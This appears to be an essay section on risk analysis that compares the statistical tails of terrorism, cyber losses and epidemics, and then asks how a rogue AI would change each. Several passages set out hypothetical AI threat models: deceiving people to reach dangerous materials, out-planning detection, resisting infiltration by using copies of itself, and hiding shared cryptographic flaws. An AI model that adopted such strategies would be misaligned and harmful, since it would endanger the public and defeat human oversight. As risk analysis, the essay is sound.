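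The journalist Justin Fox used the term "bathtub fallacy" for comparisons between deaths from terrorism and deaths from household accidents such as bathtub drownings. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, sets out Fox's reasons and broadly agrees with them. One is that bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are useful. Another is that terrorism attacks the institutions that hold a society together, so a fiftyfold rise in attacks would threaten civil order in a way that a fiftyfold rise in drownings would not. Fox's main objection is that household accidents are numerous, small and unrelated, so their total barely changes from year to year, whereas terrorism has a heavy tail, and even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict future deaths. Similarly, American house prices had not fallen nationally for more than 50 years before 2006, and the belief that they never would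 made the crash worse.

Mueller and Stewart reply that plenty of natural hazards are uneven too. Tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from year to year, and nobody thinks the risk is impossible to analyse. They also accuse writers who emphasise extreme events of selection bias, for studying the shocks that changed history and leaving out the ones that didn't.

The tornado comparison is weak. Terrorism killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001, nearly 400 times the average of about eight a year over the following 15 years. Fox is right that the average for a single country is unstable.

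The worldwide average is more reliable. If the tail exponent is 1.38 and the power law continues indefinitely, attacks larger than the one on New York account for only about an eighth of the expected deaths from attacks that kill 12 or more, so ignoring them would cause only a moderate error. With an exponent below 1, such attacks would account for nearly all of the expected deaths, and Mueller and Stewart's argument would fail. Their case for acceptance therefore depends on terrorists continuing to use roughly the weapons they have used so far.

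They answer the objection about fear better. Their estimates include lost tourism, economic disruption and general anxiety, which often cost far more than the deaths. They put the total cost of the 2005 London bombings at $5 billion, of which the 52 lives account for $400 million. Even so, American domestic counter-terrorism, at $115 billion a year, would have to prevent 23 attacks of that size annually to pay for itself.

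### Why attacks have stayed small

Most terrorists use weapons that can't kill very many people. Mueller and Stewart find remarkably little innovation since 2001 apart from the use of vehicles as weapons, which was already an old idea. When Clauset and colleagues sorted attacks by weapon and counted the injured as well as the dead, the tail exponent was about 1.4 for firearms, 1.5 for explosives and 1.6 for knives. For chemical and biological weapons it was 0.5, which implies a much greater chance of very large attacks, but that estimate rests on only 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest is inflated.

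A better weapon usually takes longer to prepare, and this exposes the plotters. Clauset and colleagues built a simple model of the trade-off. The number of people an attack could kill grows by a constant proportion with each month of planning, up to some limit that the weapon or target imposes. In each month there is also a constant chance that the police catch the plotters or that they give up. If the potential harm grows at rate g and plots come to an end at rate d, the attacks that do take place follow a power law with

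tail exponent = d / g

An exponent of 1.38 would mean that only about one plot in 24 survives long enough for its potential death toll to grow tenfold. In the model, states and terrorists adapt to each other and end up about evenly matched, with a slight advantage to the state because it lasts longer, which is why the exponent might be a little above 1. Planning for 11 September apparently began in 1996. By contrast, the men who tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005 seem to have been copying the bombings of two weeks earlier, and none of their main charges exploded.

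Clauset and colleagues call this a toy model. Nobody has measured d and g separately, and many other processes also produce power laws. Still, the model fits the known cases reasonably well and makes clear what would have to change for the tail to become heavier.

Secrecy also limits how many people can take part. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse of civilisation. They think a few of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to. But one person can rarely acquire the means, and a group needs members who share the aim. Family loyalty or thrill-seeking might lead someone to join an ordinary terrorist group, but is unlikely to lead them to join a plan to kill everyone. That takes an ideology, and few ideologies call for it. Their main candidates are beliefs that the world must end so that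 a better one can begin, forms of environmentalism that regard humanity as a disease, and the philosophical view that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could imply that human life should end.

Most terrorists also want an audience. This gives them a reason to kill more people, since a larger attack gets more coverage and makes the group look stronger. But this is true only up to a point, because extinction would leave nobody to coerce or impress.

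Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, did not have this restraint. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to bring about an apocalyptic war from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in parliament, it tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

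Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer people than many ordinary bombings have, and it is good evidence that a group can want a catastrophe without being able to cause one. But it is a single case, and it shows what one group could do with the skills and materials available then. The harm ceiling it supports is therefore based on capability and can rise.

The police stop many planned terrorist attacks. Mueller and Stewart count 124 Islamist plots against the United States from 11 September 2001 to the end of 2017. Terrorists carried out 27 in some form, killing people in ten, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Most of the plotters were inept, and some got as far as they did only with help from FBI infiltrators. Mueller and Stewart estimate that without the arrests the death toll might have risen from six a year to 12 or perhaps 18. This estimate depends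 on judging what the plotters would have done, but it would have to be hundreds of times too low to justify counterterrorism spending.

Their own explanation is that there are very few terrorists outside war zones. A determined attacker could easily shoot people in a shopping centre or derail a train, and no government can guard every such target. If many people wanted to do this, there would be far more attacks. On this view, policing does less to keep the attack rate low than the scarcity of attackers does.

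### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term, though it is possible in theory. They distinguish a direct attack from two less obvious routes.

They consider engineered pathogens the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly use to kill everyone directly. Because pathogens spread, even a small group faces no obvious limit on the harm it can do. But natural barriers and medical responses still make extinction very hard to achieve, and experts disagree about how quickly biotechnology will remove the technical obstacles. A stolen nuclear weapon could destroy part of a city. To do worse, terrorists would have to trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, for instance by faking a missile warning or making an attack look like the work of a rival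 government. That might take less equipment, but it depends on frightened officials reacting exactly as the terrorists expect.

Terrorists could also sabotage a defence against another disaster. If an asteroid were approaching, a sympathiser inside the space agency could wreck the mission to deflect it. This would take modest skills and no weapon, but it would work only during the short period when a delay would be fatal.

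The last route is an attack that leads to a global disaster no one intended. A government might respond to a large attack by diverting money from pandemic or asteroid defences. Or it might rush to deploy a superintelligent AI without safeguards to hunt the terrorists.

Across all of these, Kallenborn and Ackerman find that skill and luck tend to substitute for each other. A group with great technical ability could do enormous harm by itself, while a group with little would need favourable circumstances. Terrorists have so far had neither, which has probably protected the world more than any restraint on their part. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that AI and other new technologies may lower the barriers considerably.

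Their ratings are preliminary judgements, as they acknowledge. Nobody would be around to study a successful attempt at extinction, so researchers can examine only failed attempts, and a successful one might look quite different.

### Hamas and "mowing the grass"

Israel applied a managed-threat doctrine to Hamas for about 15 years. Its strategists assumed that nobody could resolve the conflict in the foreseeable future. They expected periodic military operations to destroy some of Hamas's weapons, deter it for a while and bring a few years of quiet before Israel had to repeat them. They called this "mowing the grass". Large campaigns followed in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021.

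On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages (FDD, *IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians*, 2025). Israel had just under 10 million residents, so this was about one death for every 8,000 residents.

The Israeli military's inquiry blamed a false belief about what Hamas wanted. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that officers had assumed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a large-scale war, and that Hamas had used deception to encourage this assumption. DW reports that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war and considered carrying one out in May 2021, during the last of Israel's campaigns. Lappin, a journalist who covers the Israeli military, reports that an expert panel reviewed 25 separate inquiries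 and listed among the main causes a failure to engage with Hamas's invasion plan, which Israel knew about and called "Jericho Wall".

The October 7 attack was shocking, but its size fit the historical pattern. If it counts as one attack, the power law fitted to attacks from 1968 to 2007 implies that one that large happens somewhere in the world about once every three or four decades. Israel's ceiling on the harm it expected from Hamas came from a theory about Hamas's aims. The theory survived because Israel would have seen the same quiet after each campaign whether Hamas had been deterred or was preparing something bigger.

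People draw very different lessons from this. Israel Today reports that the military inquiry concluded it is wrong to "manage" a conflict with an enemy that seeks your destruction. Elli Lieberman argues in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023*, written for the Israeli security institute INSS, that limited campaigns trapped Israel in a war of attrition, which favours the weaker side. Iron Dome, the system that shoots down Hamas's rockets, made this situation easier to tolerate, because putting up with the rockets seemed preferable to a ground war. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2023) took almost the opposite view, that no military strategy could have contained the violence for long while Gazans had no prospect of anything better.

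Governments choose to manage a threat partly so that they can spend less on it and think about other things, which predictably leads to neglect. A defender of the doctrine may well be right that Israel carried it out badly, and that better intelligence and more troops on the border would have stopped the attack, but the doctrine made those failures more likely. Neglect is most dangerous when the ceiling depends on the enemy's aims, because the enemy can change them in secret.

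### Denying the means of catastrophe

Governments that put up with ordinary terrorism have never taken the same attitude to nuclear or biological terrorism. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. States have no comparable obligation for knives or lorries. In effect, they hold ordinary attacks down to a level they can live with, and try to keep the means of a catastrophic attack out of terrorists' hands altogether.

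Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, took the second part to an extreme. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the "one percent doctrine".

A 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, which justifies a vigorous response. Treating that chance as a certainty exaggerates the expected toll a hundredfold and removes any reason to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting. Mueller and Stewart blame the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely on fantasies about a state giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. They say the war killed more people than the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

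They also think the fear of nuclear terrorism was overblown from the start. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, which comes to 91% over 11 years. No such attack happened, and no group seems to have come close. Terrorists would have to trust corrupt foreign officials and criminals, obtain closely guarded material, run a workshop staffed by skilled scientists, and deliver an untested bomb, all without attracting attention.

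Those obstacles exist partly because governments chose to guard nuclear material closely. The absence of nuclear terrorism is therefore some evidence that denying terrorists the means of attack works, as well as evidence that the forecasters exaggerated the threat. The record alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The two-part policy works best where governments can restrict the means of catastrophe without restricting much else. Nuclear weapons are an unusually favourable case because they require rare materials that few places produce. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that biotechnology has many peaceful uses and that its techniques spread quickly to ordinary laboratories. A government can restrict enriched uranium without much inconvenience to anyone else, but restricting the tools of biology could slow medicine, including the vaccines that would limit an outbreak.

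### Limits that depend on human attackers

A rogue AI with a lorry would face the same physical limits as a terrorist with one, and it would need people or robots to handle uranium or nerve agents. Controls on dangerous materials should therefore still work against it, at least until it can recruit or deceive people with access to those materials.

If Mueller and Stewart are right that terrorism is rare mainly because few people are willing to carry out attacks, the terrorism record offers little reassurance about AI, which can be copied. Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about groups is also much weaker for AI, because copies of one system would probably share its aims and would not need an ideology to unite them.

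Terrorists' wish for an audience is a human motive, or at least a political one. An AI system pursuing some unrelated goal would have no use for publicity, so it would lack the terrorist's reasons to kill people conspicuously and to leave survivors. Which of these differences mattered more would depend on the goal.

Police methods would need to change the most. Informants and undercover agents work because plotters have to trust one another, but police might have no way to infiltrate a group of copies of the same AI. However, software needs computers, electricity and network connections, which people can monitor. An AI plot would not obviously be harder to detect than a human one, but it could easily be faster. In Clauset and colleagues' model, if an attacker planned twice as fast and the authorities still stopped the same share of plots each month, the tail exponent would fall from 1.38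 to 0.69. The largest possible attacks would then account for most of the expected harm, and the authorities would have to stop plots at twice the rate to restore the old pattern.

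## Loss records and models of cyberattacks on infrastructure

A rogue AI would probably find other computers the easiest thing to attack, because it would need no dangerous materials or human recruits. Decades of attacks by human hackers give some idea of how much damage such attacks can do. Most of the recorded harm is financial. Cyberattacks have killed very few people so far, but one that cut off electricity for weeks could kill many.

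### The cost of the largest attacks

The costliest cyberattack since 2008 is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software to at least 65 countries in 2017. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published estimates for 24 events since 1998 that each had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. It lists none in 2025 and does not cover 2026. The table shows the events from 2017 onwards.

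| Event | Year | Chosen estimate | In 2025 dollars | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10bn | $13bn | $3bn to $57bn |
| WannaCry (ransomware) | 2017 | $4bn | $5.2bn | $4bn |
| CrowdStrike (faulty software update) | 2024 | $1.7bn | $1.7bn | $1bn to $5.4bn |
| Change Healthcare (medical payments) | 2024 | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | $1.6bn |
| MOVEit (file-transfer software) | 2023 | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn to $15.8bn |
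| CDK (software for car dealers) | 2024 | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |

Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* notes that the CrowdStrike outage was an accident but that its economic effects resembled those of an attack. Johansmeyer leaves out attacks on a single company, such as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, because such losses do not necessarily spread through the economy in the same way, according to his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026). The omission matters because the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body, put the Jaguar Land Rover loss at £1.9 billion, more than the loss from any event in the table after 2017.

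The 24 events together cost about $356 billion, only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb cyberattacks, and that governments might do better to spend more on recovery and less on trying to prevent every attack. This approach is close to a managed-threat doctrine for computer security.

He also concludes that the danger has declined, because 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. But the early figures are the least reliable. The only source for eight events is mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear, and other estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. If those sources exaggerated, both the total losses and the decline are smaller than they appear.

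### Why the statistical studies disagree

A low total of recorded losses is weak evidence of a low harm ceiling, because the largest possible attack may not have happened yet. The tail exponent, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, is more informative. Most published estimates of it for cyber losses are below 1, which means the average loss depends mostly on the largest possible events.

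Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed the number of personal records stolen in 956 thefts, mostly in the United States between 2000 and 2008. For thefts of more than about 70,000 records, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1, and it was similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. They explain the heavy tail by the sizes of the victims. A few organisations are enormous, and one with ten times as many employees could lose about 20 times as many records. Once thieves were inside, taking many records seems to have been about as easy as taking a few, so the ceiling on each theft was roughly the number of records the victim held.

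In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), Malavasi, Peters and colleagues analysed 3,792 financial losses between 2008 and 2020 and found exponents generally below 1, whatever the industry or type of incident. A malicious data breach cost $25 million on average, but the median was about $500,000. The data cover much more than hacking. Over a third of the losses came from the unauthorised use of personal information to contact people or publicise facts about them, and the category with the highest average loss was errors in processing orders and other transactions.

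*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints to the French gendarmerie and found that the expected loss is finite, which means the tail exponent is above 1.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to count the victims of events that had hit at least two organisations. They found more than 150 such events, as well as four of the events on Johansmeyer's list. The tail exponent of the victim counts was 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times as rare.

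To convert the number of victims into dollar losses, they valued the largest event, MOVEit, at $2 billion and scaled up from there. On that basis, the world should expect a loss of at least $200 billion about once in 206 years and one of at least $2 trillion about once in 906 years. The rarer loss costs more per year on average, at about $2.2 billion for a $2 trillion loss compared with about $1 billion for a $200 billion loss.

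These forecasts are very uncertain. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamplings of their data, the 206-year figure had a standard deviation of 621 years. Curves that fall faster at large sizes fitted slightly better than the power law, but not significantly. As with terrorism, we cannot tell from the data whether there is a ceiling.

Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from their units. Suppose that the cost of a theft grows in proportion to the number of stolen records raised to some power β. Then

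exponent for money = exponent for records / β

Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, which makes β less than 1. If the exponent for records is 0.7, the exponent for money is above 1 if stealing ten times as many records costs less than five times as much. The exponent for money also depends on which victims a dataset covers. The French complaints presumably include many from individuals and small firms, which have less to lose than the companies in commercial databases.

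Johansmeyer's reassuring conclusion comes from comparing total losses, not from finding a lighter tail. A power law fitted to his 24 losses, starting at $800 million, has an exponent of about 0.5. This is probably too low, because smaller events attract less publicity and some will be missing, and it is uncertain because it rests on only 24 rough estimates. But his figures do not contradict the studies that find a heavy tail, since a heavy-tailed threat usually produces a modest total before its first really large event.

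### What has kept the damage down

Johansmeyer's better argument is that people can usually undo the damage from a cyberattack. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024) compares two power cuts. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine, and power returned within six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to replace over 22,000 poles and 5,000 transformers that the storm had destroyed. Johansmeyer thinks that quick repair has in effect limited the cost of cyberattacks. The CrowdStrike accident supports his view, since a bad update disabled computers around the world but probably cost less than $2 billion.

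Differences between computer systems also limit the damage. An attack that works on one company's software may fail on another's, and two power stations with the same software may use it to control different equipment. Someone who wants to black out a whole country therefore has to make attacks work on many different systems, probably without being detected in any of them.

Malware that spreads by itself avoids some of that work, but the attacker loses control of where it goes. NotPetya did much of its damage to companies outside Ukraine. An attacker with a particular enemy in mind, or one who fears retaliation, has good reason to avoid it. Spreading also gives people warning. As news of NotPetya got around, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers by hand.

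Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, combines several of these difficulties into one theory. He argues that when hackers improve the speed, intensity or control of an operation, they make the others worse. They have to make the victim's own systems do the damage, so they must stay hidden until it happens. A victim who discovers them, he explains in Lawfare, can cancel their passwords, fix the flaw they used and remove the malware. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the system and are more likely to make mistakes. Those who want a bigger effect usually need deeper access, which takes longer to get and is harder to hide. In his case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, he finds that cyber operations achieved little.

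Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off affects any operation that relies on secret access, and that such operations therefore become less effective as their goals become more urgent and important.

Even if Maschmeyer is right about why cyberattacks are not very useful to states, he has not shown that they cannot do great harm. NotPetya was fast and destructive because its creators gave up control of it. That loss of control is a drawback for a state, but not for an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt.

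### Modelled worst cases

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published two of the best-known worst-case scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015) assumes that a cyberattack cuts off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The estimated loss ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on how much equipment the attackers damage and how long the power stays off. The 2023 scenario assumes that an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world, with an estimated loss of $3.5 trillion over five years. Both estimates measure economic losses and exclude deaths.

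Johansmeyer finds the $3.5 trillion figure hard to believe because it is more than ten times the cost of all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years. That objection would be strong if losses had a light tail, but with an exponent of 0.74, a single event can easily exceed the sum of all earlier losses. His other objection, that such scenarios extrapolate far from very little data, is harder to answer.

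Other models give much smaller losses. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of six extreme scenarios by Martin Eling and two co-authors, who put the losses at between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. According to an article from the American Academy of Actuaries, the model starts with the industries that the attack hits directly, then follows the disruption through their customers and suppliers as each industry recovers. It was meant to make the scenarios comparable, because earlier ones had used assumptions too different to allow comparison.

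The largest of those losses is a hundredth of the Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion for payments. The gap probably comes mostly from assumptions about how far the disruption spreads and how long it lasts, which we can learn least about from past attacks. Even the Lloyd's figure, though, is less than 1% of what the world produces in five years. A loss of that size would be comparable to a bad recession, and people would recover from it.

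### How a long power cut kills people

A power cut of a few hours mostly costs money. Shops close and factories stop, but hospitals have generators and phone networks have batteries. After a day or two, the backups begin to fail. Hospitals need more diesel, but filling stations need electricity to pump it, and drivers need working phones to know where to take it. Water pumps and sewage works stop. Insulin and other refrigerated medicines get warm, and people who depend on oxygen machines at home run out of battery power. In very hot or cold weather, old people start dying in their homes. Repair crews also need fuel and phones, so repairs tend to take longer when the power has been out for a long time.

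In a population of 93 million Americans, about 2,300 people die on an ordinary day. If a two-week blackout raised this by a quarter, which is roughly what happened in New York during the blackout of August 2003, a rough estimate is that 8,000 more people would die. That is nearly three times the toll of 11 September, and about as many deaths as the 1 in a million limit would allow worldwide in a year. The true number could be much lower if power returned quickly to most areas, or much higher, since the New York blackout lasted only about a day and the death rate would probably keep rising as supplies ran out.

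Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, considers a blackout of this size highly improbable. He compares past power failures and finds that those caused by hackers were milder and easier to fix than people had feared, and that none of the power failures led to significant civil unrest. This is fair evidence about attacks that interfere with software, but it is less useful for attacks that wreck equipment, because those leave physical damage to repair, as hurricanes do. Engineers can reinstall software in hours, but a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. The ceiling on deaths from a grid attack depends heavily on whether the attackers can do lasting physical damage and on how many spares the power companies keep.

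### Attackers that automate

The attacks in these records needed skilled people to plan them, and such people are scarce, but criminals are starting to do without them. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack carried out entirely by AI. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the system looked for newly fixed flaws in common software and attacked computers that still had them, mostly those of French media, entertainment and education websites. People built the system and chose to use it, so it was not rogue AI, but nobody directed the individual steps.

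*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attack had harmed. Google's chief threat analyst said that most attackers were still targeting known flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. ITPro describes another Google case, in which a criminal used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

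Attackers are also using more flaws that software makers do not yet know about. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may not explain all of the increase, but in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google had already identified a tool that exploited such a flaw and that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks it may have stopped them.

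Automation clearly makes attacks faster, but it is less certain that it removes Maschmeyer's trade-off. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American military hackers take weeks or months mainly because their organisation grew out of an intelligence agency that valued patience, rather than because the technology requires it. If so, an AI without those habits could be faster and lose nothing. But the attackers in Google's report did lose something, because their tools left obvious traces. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

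The protection from differences between systems looks weaker. Much of it comes from the work an attacker must do to study each target and adapt the attack. An AI that can run many copies of itself could study a thousand targets at once. The ceiling that Maillart and Sornette found, the size of a single victim, would then no longer be a useful guide to the harm from one campaign. Power stations should be harder to attack than websites, because an attacker needs to know about the physical equipment and has few chances to practise. Google's fully automated case involved websites, so it is not evidence that AI can do the same to a power grid.

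AI could also give attackers more control over where their malware spreads. Ordinary malware copies itself wherever it can, whereas an AI agent could examine each computer and leave alone those that aren't targets. States would then have one less reason to hold back. A rogue AI might not care about bystanders, but it would have its own reason to avoid a general blackout, since it needs electricity and working data centres.

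Repair seems the most reliable of these limits, but responders have mostly dealt with one event at a time. Companies hire the same few specialist firms to clean up after an attack, and power companies lend each other crews. An AI that attacked hundreds of companies at once would leave many waiting for help, and one that stayed hidden in their networks could undo the repairs. Defenders will also have AI, which should help them find intruders and rebuild software faster but will not do much to increase the supply of power transformers.

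### Flaws that many systems share

Suppose that ten power companies each have a 10% chance of falling to an attack in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten fall in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in something all ten use, and can break into any of them through it. The probability that all ten fall is then at least 1 in 100. This is true however much the companies' other systems differ, so the size of the worst attack depends mostly on what they have in common.

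Nearly all computer systems use cryptography to keep messages secret and to check that a software update or a payment order is genuine. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography in use on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they affect every product that relies on it, however carefully its makers wrote the code. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled financial markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*.

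The main reply is that people can replace an algorithm. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems to the new standards several years from now, but will instead finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Testing the models before release also helped, because it let the companies warn the government while the weaknesses were still secret.

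Replacement therefore limits the harm from a shared flaw only if defenders have enough time. Two rich software companies that are treating the matter as urgent still need months. Power and water companies will probably need much longer, because they use equipment that they expect to last for decades, and some of it can't be updated remotely. New algorithms also can't protect encrypted messages that someone copied years ago and can read once the old algorithm fails. In this case the developers found the weaknesses first and reported them. A rogue AI that found a similar flaw would have no reason to tell anyone, and the replacement might begin only after the first attack.

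## Experiments and outbreak data on AI and biological weapons

A contagious disease multiplies after its release, so if the outbreak takes hold, the final death toll depends little on the attacker's resources. If every case leads to two more, one case could in theory grow to more than 8 billion in 33 rounds of infection. Starting with a thousand cases shortens this by only about ten rounds. This growth is the strongest reason to doubt that a single attack has a harm ceiling low enough to tolerate.

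Past outbreaks give some idea of how bad an uncontrolled epidemic can be. Experiments provide early, partial evidence on whether AI makes it much easier to start one deliberately.

### Deaths in past epidemics

Deaths from epidemics have a much heavier tail than deaths from terrorism. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with known durations and death tolls, it calculates the intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The tail exponent was 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense was only about five times as rare. The same curve fitted very different diseases across an almost ten-thousandfold range of intensity.

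The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. If new epidemics keep appearing as often as they did between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one at least that intense about every 400 years, and one at least as intense as COVID-19 about every 59 years. If their curve relating intensity to frequency holds for larger pandemics, one ten times as intense as the 1918 pandemic should happen about once in 2,000 years and would now kill about 450 million people a year. They left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, and everything after 1945, so the curve describes diseases that medicine did little to stop.

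Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, went back further and counted total deaths. Their data cover 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. They took the world's population as the harm ceiling, stretched the scale so that the ceiling moved to infinity, fitted a curve to the stretched data and converted the results back. The tail exponent was about 0.62. Half of the epidemics killed fewer than 76,000 people, but the estimated average was 7 million. This is higher than the recorded average of 4.9 million because the record doesn't yet include the largest epidemics that the curve allows.

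This rough estimate depends mainly on the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and its margin of error is wide enough to allow an exponent above 1. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal curve, which has a finite mean even without a ceiling, fits the data at least as well as a power law. The power law fit comparably well only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as he left out more of the smaller ones.

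Corral's objection is statistically correct, but it makes little difference to policy. With his fitted values and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, the average epidemic would kill about 14 million people, twice as many as Cirillo and Taleb estimated. Both averages are more than a million times the 4.35 deaths in a typical deadly terrorist attack. However, the record includes only outbreaks that killed at least 1,000 people. Most outbreaks die out long before that, and a deliberate one might too.

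### Natural limits on an epidemic

No epidemic has come close to killing everyone. The worst in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed about 150 million people, and several things kept it and other epidemics from killing more.

The first is immunity. As people recover or die, the disease runs out of people to infect. If each case at first infects R others, the epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is two thirds when R is 3. It still infects more people on the way down. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody is immune at the start, the share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies

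z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

This gives 94% for R = 3 and 31% for R = 1.2. How many of these people die depends on the disease, and usually most survive.

People also change their behaviour when they see others dying. Marani and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to slow it. People on remote islands or in isolated villages may also have enough warning to close themselves off.

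These limits might be weaker against a designed pathogen. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and whether they also kill is mostly incidental, so the historical record may not include the worst combination of spread and lethality that biology allows. Distance and caution depend less on the pathogen than immunity does. They are probably the main reason to agree with Kallenborn and Ackerman that human extinction would be very hard to achieve this way, but they would not prevent a pandemic far worse than any in the record.

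### Tests of the newest models

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gave results for the model that OpenAI had released the month before. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested several versions, including some with safeguards turned off. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Its score was only about three points higher than the previous model's, and it did worse than that model on two other biology tests.

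A model with a high score on such a test can answer questions that most specialists get wrong, but the test doesn't measure whether someone without training could use the answers or get the equipment and materials. The scores also leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they overstate how much help an ordinary user would get.

Small changes in the average score can be misleading too. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

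OpenAI rated its own model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, below the model's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation on a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science used brief, open-ended requests to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine its knowledge into anything creative or novel. This is some reassurance about entirely new weapons, but the test was small, and an attacker may not need a new idea.

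Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a novel weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's tests depend heavily on human labour, and that the newest automated test it knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic had also concluded that the earlier Mythos 5 could not replace this expertise, but said the judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

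For another of its 2026 models, Anthropic ran a planning trial with 33 participants. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 when they could use the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. A developer has a commercial interest in finding that its product stays below a threshold, but it can also test versions of the model that outsiders rarely see. All of these tests cover advice and planning, which are only part of what an attack would require.

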